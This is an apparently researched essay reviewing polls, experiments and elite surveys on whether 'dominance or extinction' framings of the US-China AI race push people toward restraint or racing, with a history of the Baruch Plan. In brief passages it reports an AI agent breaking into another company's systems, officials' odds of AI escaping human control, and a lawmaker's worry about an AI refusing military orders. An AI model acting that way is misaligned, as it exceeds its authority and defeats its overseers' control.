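An early experiment on the AI race, which Zhang and Dafoe described in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, comes closer to the question of rivalry. GovAI is a research centre on AI governance. All the participants, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Three groups then read a short news article:

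- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The war-risk article warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

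Participants then responded to two statements. One supported more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other supported working hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the war-risk article had a clear effect, which was to lower support for military investment. GovAI reports the fall as "27%" without saying what it is a percentage of. It could mean 27 percentage points, 27 percent of the control group's level, or 0.27 points on the disagree-to-agree scale. The last is the most plausible, because researchers usually score such answers in points and a single short article rarely changes opinions by anything like 27 percentage points. It is safest to use the result as evidence that the article lowered support, but not of how much.

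None of the articles clearly raised support for cooperation. The nationalist article didn't clearly raise support for military investment either, which is mildly reassuring for people who worry that talk of a race makes voters want to race. But all participants had already read that a race was under way, so the experiment could not measure the effect of introducing that idea. Oddly, the Hawking article had no clear effect, even though it contained the same warning as the Musk article. The messenger may have mattered, or the hopeful part may have softened the warning. Testing three articles on two statements also gave six chances for a result to look significant by luck.

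Support for more military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperation with China (the correlation was −0.05). A message could therefore raise support for a treaty without changing support for the race. Readers of the war-risk article were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives, and GovAI suggested that future messages explain how military investment makes cooperation harder.

In 2026 a researcher tried to change attitudes to cooperation more directly, in two small randomised experiments with Americans. In the first, with 39 people, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and most eventually concluded that nobody should have it. In the second, with 40 people, participants imagined being president and decided whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise produced a statistically significant change in support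 for cooperation.

These null results do not rule out a moderate effect. With 40 people split evenly into two groups, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. That is three times the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. An effect of that average size would reach significance only about one time in seven. Average agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI was also already above 6 on a seven-point scale, which left little room for an increase.

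The strike result is harder to dismiss, even though the sample was small. Ninety percent of conservatives authorised the attack, compared with 20 percent of liberals, yet the two groups did not differ detectably in their support for cooperation. Someone who endorses a joint international project in a survey may still choose force when she imagines a rival about to gain a decisive advantage, and general questions about cooperation would not reveal this.

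### Which rules people choose

Other researchers have asked about policies directly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. For example, a phone company could show people many pairs of imaginary phones that differ in price, battery life and camera, then use their choices to work out how much each feature affects the decision, without asking anyone to explain it.

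Here the packages were proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs. Because the features varied independently of what people thought about AI, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how each one affected people's choices.

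People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when its aim was safety than when it was innovation. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. People chose safety proposals more often in all seven countries, although the difference in China was not statistically significant.

The country results are less encouraging for an international slowdown, because the two publics whose governments matter most to an AI race were the least enthusiastic about rules that would bind both countries. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. This group is much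 broader than the elites who make AI policy, but the result gives some reason to expect those elites to be less cautious than the public.

People can also prefer safety to innovation without supporting a slowdown. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) came closer to measuring support for a slowdown, with a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters. Many of its questions made respondents choose between two policies. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. The wording probably increased that margin, because the standards were described as guarding against bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the alternative left users responsible for illegal activity. Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered.

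| Choice offered to voters | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Most voters accepted a ban on systems more powerful than today's when the only alternative was to do nothing, but two-thirds chose standards when that was an option. Yet in the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which comes close to a conditional ban. The question included no competing policy and did not use the word "ban".

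Of all the poll results, these come closest to comparing a binary framing with a longer list, but they concern policies rather than outcomes. They give some support to campaigners who worry that naming moderate possibilities will weaken the case for drastic action. If people treat outcomes as they treat policies, telling them about a lasting balance of power or slow, ordinary change could make a full halt seem excessive. It could also persuade people who would otherwise have chosen no rules to support some standards, but this would help slow a race only if those standards delayed anything.

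In the same poll, majorities supported federal oversight under all eight wordings of the question, though support varied from 59 to 78 percent. In addition, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats favoured export controls to keep the technology from rivals. Speaker Mike Johnson took much the same position three months later.

### Worry about AI and support for military AI

The result that most challenges the hope that alarm will lead to restraint comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

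Jungherr and colleagues had predicted that people who saw AI as riskier would be less supportive of military AI, but found the opposite. Among people with similar views on AI's benefits, the use of force and several other matters, each additional point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, with both measured on seven-point scales. The relationship also held for the fully autonomous system, which was the least popular use in every country.

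One possible explanation, which critics of the binary framing would give, is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous expect other countries to arm themselves with it and conclude that their own country must do the same. Another is that some people regard AI as important and so rate both its risks and its military uses highly. Jungherr and colleagues could not tell which was right, because they measured everything at one time and did not show anyone a message. Their risk scale also mixed existential threats with job losses, manipulation of voters and loss of control over people's lives. The relationship was also small, and belief in AI's benefits predicted support for military AI more than four times as strongly.

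In GovAI's experiment, by contrast, a warning about danger lowered support for military investment. That warning was about a war caused by the race, whereas Jungherr and colleagues asked about risks from AI in general. People may want their own army to have AI if they fear the technology, but want less of it if they fear the arms race. If that is right, campaigners should talk about the dangers of racing as well as those of superintelligence. The two studies were done years apart and measured different things, so this hypothesis should be tested before campaigns change because of it.

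Whether voters would punish a president for slowing down also depends on how much they want the United States to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) described the public as strongly supportive of the race. In its spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 37 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI 10 on a 0-to-10 scale, and 72 percent rated it 6 or higher. About as many were similarly concerned about China becoming the leader.

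Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) seems to show less public interest in leading than RAND's survey did, but much of the difference comes from where each organisation divided its scale. Of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June 2026, 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent called it not too important or not at all important. The first two groups together make up 77 percent who attach at least some importance to leading, close to the 72 percent in RAND's upper range. The scales are too different to show whether opinion changed in the year between the surveys.

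Pew's results show whom advocates of a slowdown would have to persuade. Fifty-four percent of Republicans considered leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. So did 56 percent of people aged 65 and over, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Three times as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was. People who believe their country is already behind may think that slowing down means losing.

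Neither survey asked what people would give up to lead. A voter can call leadership important and still prefer mandatory standards to no regulation, as 77 percent of Republicans did when the AI Policy Institute asked them to choose between the two. To learn how much the wish to lead would limit a slowdown, a pollster would have to ask whether people would accept a smaller lead in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe, and whether their answer changes if China accepts the same limits.

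### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared the binary framing with a longer list of outcomes. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with the public, and much of the questionnaire already exists. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI development separately from support for banning advanced AI, using three statements for each. Adding GovAI's two statements would cover military investment and cooperation with China. Measuring all four attitudes would be important because many people support both cooperation and an arms build-up.

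The texts would need more care than the questions, because the short and long lists would have to be equally alarming and cover treaties equally. One solution is to write four texts. Two would describe only dominance and extinction, and two would add war, a coup and a lasting balance of power. One text in each pair would also explain how an agreement could work. The researchers could first test the texts on a small group and adjust them until readers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were similar across all four. They would also have to choose which binary message to test, since "we win or we all die" and "whoever wins, everyone dies" imply opposite policies.

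Researchers would need about 400 readers per text to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two texts. Four texts and a control group would require about 2,000 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for any one of their experiments. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many. A survey company can recruit 2,000 voters in a few days, but Congress has only 535 voting members, and few of them answer researchers' questionnaires.

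## What is known about US legislators and security officials

Few officials answer questionnaires, so researchers usually have to use experiments on voters to guess how a senator or general would react to a warning about AI. Political scientists have often objected to this because they assume that policymakers think differently from everyone else.

### Whether officials react like voters

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, tested that assumption in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. This gave him 162 pairs of results from 26 studies. For each pair, he checked whether the message or scenario had shifted the elites by a different amount from the public. The difference was statistically significant in 39 pairs,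 or 24 percent. Some of those would have looked significant by chance, and after he corrected for this, 19 remained, or 12 percent.

If that result holds for AI, a framing that affects voters should usually affect officials by a similar amount. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found a problem with the result. When they removed 23 pairs that weren't real tests of a political message, such as placebos, and merged others that were nearly the same, the share of significant differences between elites and the public rose to 23 percent. More importantly, only 28 of the remaining messages had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites. When a message affected neither group, elites and the public were alike only in not responding.

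Elites reacted differently to 43 percent of the 28 messages that moved the public, and the public reacted differently to 63 percent of the 30 that moved elites. These figures probably overstate the gap, because selecting results that were significant in one group favours cases where that group's effect was large by chance. Guntermann and Lenz think the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. A survey experiment on voters seems to give a reasonable first guess about how officials would react, but it is likely to be wrong fairly often when the message is powerful.

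Elites and the public also hold more similar opinions than people tend to assume. Kertzer compared 5,741 foreign policy leaders with 20,479 members of the public in 12 rounds of surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. Once he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap therefore comes from demographics, and less of it from elites' knowledge of foreign policy. Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-educated, well-paid people were less inclined to put safety before innovation. Officials mostly belong to that group, so its answers are probably a better guide to their views than the national average.

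Unlike survey respondents, officials also have to guess what voters will accept, and they often guess wrong. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and four colleagues compared 4,852 foreign policy elites with 13,687 Americans and found that elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official might therefore reject an AI treaty she likes because she expects a backlash that wouldn't come.

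Officials also decide in groups. Kertzer and three other researchers examined 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own leanings. A warning that persuades a president could therefore still fail if it persuades none of the hawkish advisers.

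Another of Kertzer's studies, with Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy, found that people who rely on intuition lean towards retaliation and shows of resolve, while careful analysis leads more often to diplomacy. The evidence included an experiment that made people answer quickly and an analysis of Cold War texts by American officials. This is some reason to worry about a message that is both frightening and urgent. An official who hears that China is months from permanent dominance may feel that she has no time for the careful analysis that would lead her to negotiate, though nobody has tested this with AI.

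### The emails to state legislators

Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, did the closest thing to a framing experiment on people who make AI policy. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with information about AI and an invitation to a webinar that December.

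The six messages combined three approaches with two subjects. Each message contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, just a description of the think tank. Each presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics and social effects. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

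Schiff and Schiff counted how many legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. The journal article on the experiment, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that engagement was 34 percent higher with a story than with the control message and 28 percent higher with expert information. These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 legislators had engaged with the control message, 13 or 14 would have engaged with a story. The researchers treat the two results as equal.

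In the experiment, state legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical harm as in economic competition. This result gives little support to advocates who mention China because they think legislators won't listen otherwise. It may not apply in Washington, though, because state legislators don't negotiate with Beijing or fund the armed forces. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, when superintelligence was a much more obscure topic.

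A legislator might open a story about Chinese competition because she wants to race, fears a race, or has never heard of the subject, so clicks don't measure legislators' views. Legislators in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI engaged more, which suggests that many were simply trying to learn. In some offices, an aide may have clicked instead.

A story that gets attention can still reduce support for what the sender wants. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) measured state legislators' support for early childcare policies and found that narrative messages could undermine it. Childcare policy is very different from AI policy, but the result is a good reason not to read Schiff and Schiff's 34 percent as a gain in support. To test the "dominance or extinction" framing, researchers would have to ask legislators which policies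 they favoured after reading the message.

### The odds that security practitioners give

Surveys can show what officials believe before they hear a message, but not how it would change their minds. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and experts on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Of the respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council staff.

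IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and their recommendations, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already think AI is an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work. It also published the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

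IST collected the answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Mauro (2026) reports from the launch event, in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that the survey began soon after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model and ended just before the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. The same people might give higher estimates today.

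Respondents gave a median probability of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent, but 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that this would happen, which a median of 33 percent doesn't support. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording, since "outside human control" could describe either one program that escapes a test environment or a permanent takeover.

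Far fewer respondents expected mass death. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and most gave lower figures. A majority put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

These answers suggest that a warning about extinction would fail with this audience unless it explained how loss of control leads to extinction. Many security practitioners already accept that AI is powerful and that people could lose control of it, but they don't think everyone would die as a result. The low estimates of extinction risk also weaken the strategic case for restraint. In the simplest of the game-theory models, a 1 percent risk of extinction is enough to sustain an agreement only if extinction is about 99 times as bad as victory is good.

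Of the respondents who answered two questions, 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they considered acceptable, a result Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call striking. One was the question about 10 million deaths, and the other asked how high a chance of catastrophe society should tolerate for the sake of leading in AI, given the wealth and power that could bring. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both. About 25 placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one.

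The 61 percent therefore represents about 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone surveyed. The report's foreword is wrong to call them "a majority of respondents". The nine whose two answers fell in the same range might not have thought the risk exceeded their limit. Of those who answered the question about acceptable risk, 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit, 35 percent would accept less than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and 12 percent would accept a chance of 20 percent or more. Some officials would apparently take the gamble that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear, though most would not.

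The 25 or so people who put the risk above their own limit still matter because they work in or near the national security establishment. By their own figures, the country is running too much risk, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't report whether these people also want to slow down.

### Speed, safety and agreements

Respondents were almost evenly divided on the general choice between speed and safety. The largest group, 38 percent, wanted a balance, while 32 percent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, compared with 29 percent for speed. The report describes the group as slightly skewed towards caution, but the three-point gap is about three people. The gap was wider among those with strong views, with 12 percent strongly prioritising safety and 2 percent speed.

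IST also asked which kind of AI system developers should prioritise: general-purpose or narrow, with high or low autonomy. Only 10 percent chose general-purpose systems with high autonomy, which companies racing to superintelligence are trying to build. The other three combinations each attracted between 22 and 28 percent. An advocate of a slowdown could cite this result without mentioning extinction. But respondents who would not prioritise such systems may still oppose banning them, especially if China might build them.

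Official policy has been less cautious than these private views. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy concerns military use of AI, so it doesn't establish the Pentagon's view of superintelligence, but it shows that officials can know about alignment risks and still choose to move fast.

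The respondents were fairly open to international agreements. Their greatest diplomatic worry, shared by about two-thirds, was that no international norms govern military uses of AI. When asked whether the United States should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, 61 percent said yes and 10 percent said no. Many of the rest would support an agreement under certain conditions, and some doubted that anyone could enforce one.

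That doubt appeared elsewhere in the survey. About three-quarters of respondents were confident that testing and evaluation would reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but only 44 percent were confident that international coordination would, the lowest figure for any measure. These officials seem to want agreements more than they trust them to work. If Bigsby and Albarracín's findings on health warnings apply here, a speaker would gain more by showing them that a treaty could work than by making the danger sound worse.

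A treaty on AI weapons wouldn't necessarily slow frontier AI. It could keep AI out of missile launches while both countries continued training more capable models as fast as they could.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute drew modest conclusions from the survey at its launch. He wanted to give water utilities and other poorly funded organisations better cyber defences, begin detailed talks with China on the dangers of AI, and look for steps the government could take under its existing powers. He did not use the results to argue for a ban on superintelligence, although his organisation supports one.

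### What practitioners fear most

IST asked respondents to rank their three greatest concerns in several areas. The table shows some of the most common choices. Only 42 respondents, mostly specialists in defence or weapons of mass destruction, answered the questions on nuclear weapons.

| Area | Concern | Placed it in their top three |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Adversaries misusing AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
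| National security | Automated disinformation | 51% |
| National security | People gradually ceding decisions to AI | 39% |
| National security | Security flaws in AI systems | 39% |
| Military use | AI speeding up operations beyond what humans can command | 62% |
| Nuclear weapons | Mistaken or ambiguous advice from AI | 62% |
| Nuclear weapons | Overreliance on AI under time pressure | 62% |

Few of these concerns fit either half of "dominance or extinction". The closest to foreign dominance, adversary AI eroding American technological superiority, ranked third among the military concerns, behind AI outpacing human command and weapons that kill without human authorisation. In their written answers, the nuclear specialists feared a deliberate attack less than an accidental war, such as one that starts when an AI system misreads data during a crisis. Of all respondents, 54 percent expected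 AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk.

A listener who hears only two outcomes, dominance or extinction, will probably plan around the one she finds more believable. Most of these practitioners put the chance of extinction below 1 percent, so if the only alternative a speaker describes is Chinese dominance, they have an obvious reason to race. If the speaker also describes an accidental nuclear war or commanders losing control of a fast-moving battle, the practitioners hear about dangers they already take seriously and that a race would make worse. The argument against racing then doesn't depend on convincing them that AI will kill everyone.

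A longer list would need careful selection, though. The most common fear, misuse by adversaries, could lead an official to support export controls, better defences or faster American development just as easily as a slowdown. Disinformation is a weak reason to slow the training of frontier models. Even the fear of accidental war could lead to much narrower rules, which a government could adopt while still racing to superintelligence. Ninety-six percent of respondents agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70 percent that AI should not start military action on its own if this could trigger escalation between states.

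If officials think extinction is very unlikely, Soares would probably see that as more reason to tell them he thinks they are badly wrong. The survey can't refute this, because it recorded what people believed and did not test whether an argument could change their minds. But 93 percent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. If they are like the few self-described experts at Soares's Harvard talk, a blunt warning would not change their views much.

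In their written comments, respondents from the same profession described the contest with China in very different ways. Some emphasised winning it, while others wanted to spend more on arms control even if that reduced American capability. One wrote that "preventing a conflict is orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one." Another thought the decisive competition might be over whose AI models other countries' governments and armies adopt. That would be closer to a contest for market share than a race for world domination. A commission advised Congress in 2024 to start a "Manhattan Project", but several respondents preferred sharing information with companies to a project that would make the government more dependent on a few firms.

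Dominance and extinction framings both assume that superintelligence will arrive, and some practitioners reject that assumption. Most respondents expected AI with human-level ability in all fields by 2032, and the median forecast put superintelligence about five years later. But 20 said superintelligence would never follow. In their comments, several objected to organising policy around such forecasts, and some suspected companies of defining the terms to attract investment. Warnings about superintelligence won't persuade these people to slow down, though talk of a decisive advantage from it may also do little to make them race.

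The rankings depend partly on how IST asked the questions. Respondents chose from fixed lists, always in the same order, and people tend to favour items near the top. All the respondents were American, so the results can't show whether Chinese officials have the same fears.

### Local officials and Congress

An older survey shows that officials' views on AI can change quickly without a campaign to change them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covered 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance, and the officials became more pessimistic about the technology. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT became famous between the two surveys, though the results can't prove it.

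Many of the local officials answered "don't know" when asked about AI and war between great powers, subjects their work rarely involves. This limits what their answers can show about attitudes to an AI race. It also means that the first person to explain the subject to such an official might have unusual influence. The researchers knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI, which asked 690 local officials about matters such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

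There is no comparable survey of Congress. The online essay *What Washington Says About AGI* instead used AI models to assess every member's public statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for statements, and GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. Most members with a recorded position mentioned China, but only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously.

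The essay lists 21 such members with a short description of each. Seven, six Republicans and one Democrat, appear wholly or mostly concerned about losing a race to China. One of them, Representative Nancy Mace, said that if the United States fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." The other 14, including four Republicans, appear at least somewhat concerned about safety. If the descriptions are right, belief in very powerful AI leads some legislators to focus on winning the race and overlook the danger, as critics of the binary framing fear, but it leads more of them to worry about safety.

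This is weak evidence, however. The author warns that the scores are noisy and checked only some by hand. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, who may think differently from those who speak about AI often. One reader also pointed out that what politicians say in public can differ from what they believe and how they vote. For example, the essay describes Senator Elissa Slotkin as mostly concerned about losing to China, but in March 2026 she introduced a bill to restrict military uses of AI. Even perfect scores would not show which messages the members had heard or whether those messages had changed their minds.

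A meeting in April 2026 gives more direct, but much more limited, evidence of the concerns legislators raise themselves. A House Oversight subcommittee invited company executives, academics and other experts to a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report on Min's official website, describes a wide range of worries. James Walkinshaw was concerned about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and William Timmons about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses. John McGuire feared that an AI system with moral objections might stop the US military from using lethal force. Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and the energy that AI consumes. Min feared "a revolution" if Congress failed to prepare for the effects on people in members'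 districts.

One member, Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL Eli Crane, linked the race to catastrophe when he asked whether anyone on the panel thought that "in this AI race, we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He isn't on the essay's list of 21. He framed the race itself as the danger, which is closer to "whoever wins, everyone dies" than to a demand that America win. Campaigners have briefed many lawmakers, but the news report doesn't say where Crane got the idea.

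The answers he heard differed. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but wanted the government to fund serious safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI policy group, warned that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't act on national security concerns.

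## All-or-nothing nuclear messages from 1945 to the 1960s

In January 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, told Congress that the United States needed either a "realistic enforceable world agreement" outlawing atomic weapons or, with its dependable allies, "an exclusive supremacy" (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Many of the physicists who had worked under him were telling the public that the choice was between international control of the bomb and the end of civilisation.

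Both choices included an agreement, which "dominance or extinction" leaves out. If nobody agreed, people who believed the scientists would expect a catastrophe, while people who believed Groves could still hope for American supremacy. The talks failed within a year.

### The scientists' campaign

In July 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt about a future arms race. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control of atomic weapons and the materials and science behind them. Winston Churchill, whom Bohr had also approached, thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

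After Hiroshima, scientists took the same proposal to the public, and many decided that fear was the best way to win support. The historian Paul Boyer studied their campaign in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) and returned to it in *Fallout* (1998). The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey began a January 1946 magazine article with "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of a Chicago scientists' group advised one speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science along the way. A radio programme described Chicago after an atomic attack, with nobody left to identify or bury the dead. In 1947, Reader's Digest described an imaginary radioactive mist that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing within six weeks.

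The campaign's best-known book, *One World or None*, appeared in March 1946 and sold more than 100,000 copies. Its contributors included Bohr, Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to Manhattan. Edward Condon warned that enemies could smuggle bombs into a country and hide them in any room or filing cabinet. The writers thought countries had to unite at least enough to control the bomb, or there would be no world left.

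According to Boyer, the scientists' frightening articles and broadcasts always ended with a call for international control. Bigsby and Albarracín's later research on fear appeals favours this approach of naming a remedy along with the danger. Some contemporaries still objected. Bohr wanted more emphasis on what countries could achieve by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that if the scientists kept shouting, people would stop hearing them. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fear "an unreliable ally".

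### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to determine how international control could work. The committee turned to five consultants, led by Lilienthal, who produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Oppenheimer drafted much of it.

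The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries, and any plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured", or mixed with another isotope so that it would not explode. The consultants turned out to be wrong about denaturing. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage by seizing the plants on its soil if the system collapsed.

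The consultants admitted that their plan would end the American monopoly sooner, but in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they argued that it would "inevitably disappear" anyway. How much the United States would give up therefore depended on how long its lead would otherwise last. Groves usually said 20 years. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy rules kept people who disagreed with Groves from challenging him effectively, and President Truman accepted his view. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

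Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the international authority but changed the terms. He opened his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), by telling the delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick [the living] and the dead". He said they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered his own plan.

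| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous materials and plants | An international authority owns them, from the mines onwards | The authority owns or manages the dangerous ones and licenses the rest | Countries keep them, while UN committees share information and check that countries comply |
| American bombs | The US hands them over in phases once the authority exists | The US gives them up once controls and punishments are working | Every country destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
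| Violations | Openness gives other countries early warning | Swift punishment that no country can veto | Countries punish offenders under their own laws, and the great powers keep their veto |

Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, because in his view only cooperation among countries could guarantee control. The main dispute was over who would take the first risk. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory before the United States disarmed, and Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm first.

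At the end of December, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

### Why the talks failed

Baruch's stark language supported at least one of his contentious demands. "The bomb does not wait upon debate", he told the delegates, and "to delay may be to die". He used this urgency to argue that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules, and he made this demand central to his plan. The Soviet government, usually outnumbered at the United Nations, would not give up its veto, but fear of delay gave Baruch a reason to keep insisting. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto hardly mattered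 strategically, because if the system broke down the only real sanction would be the threat of war, with or without a vote.

Most delegates praised the speech but reserved comment on the proposals, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. The Spectator (1946) said there had been room for one more great speech on the bomb's horrors, but called for "a truce to great speeches" and a close study of the facts.

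Better wording would probably not have saved Baruch's plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium deposits. The plan asked it to give up both at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have made Moscow feel exposed. As in the payoff example, each government feared being the only one to hold back.

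In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had also started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet cables that show him and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, following the talks closely. In November 1946 they added permanent international inspection to their proposals, after the Americans attacked them for leaving it out. But they may never have wanted an agreement. Gromyko said 40 years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

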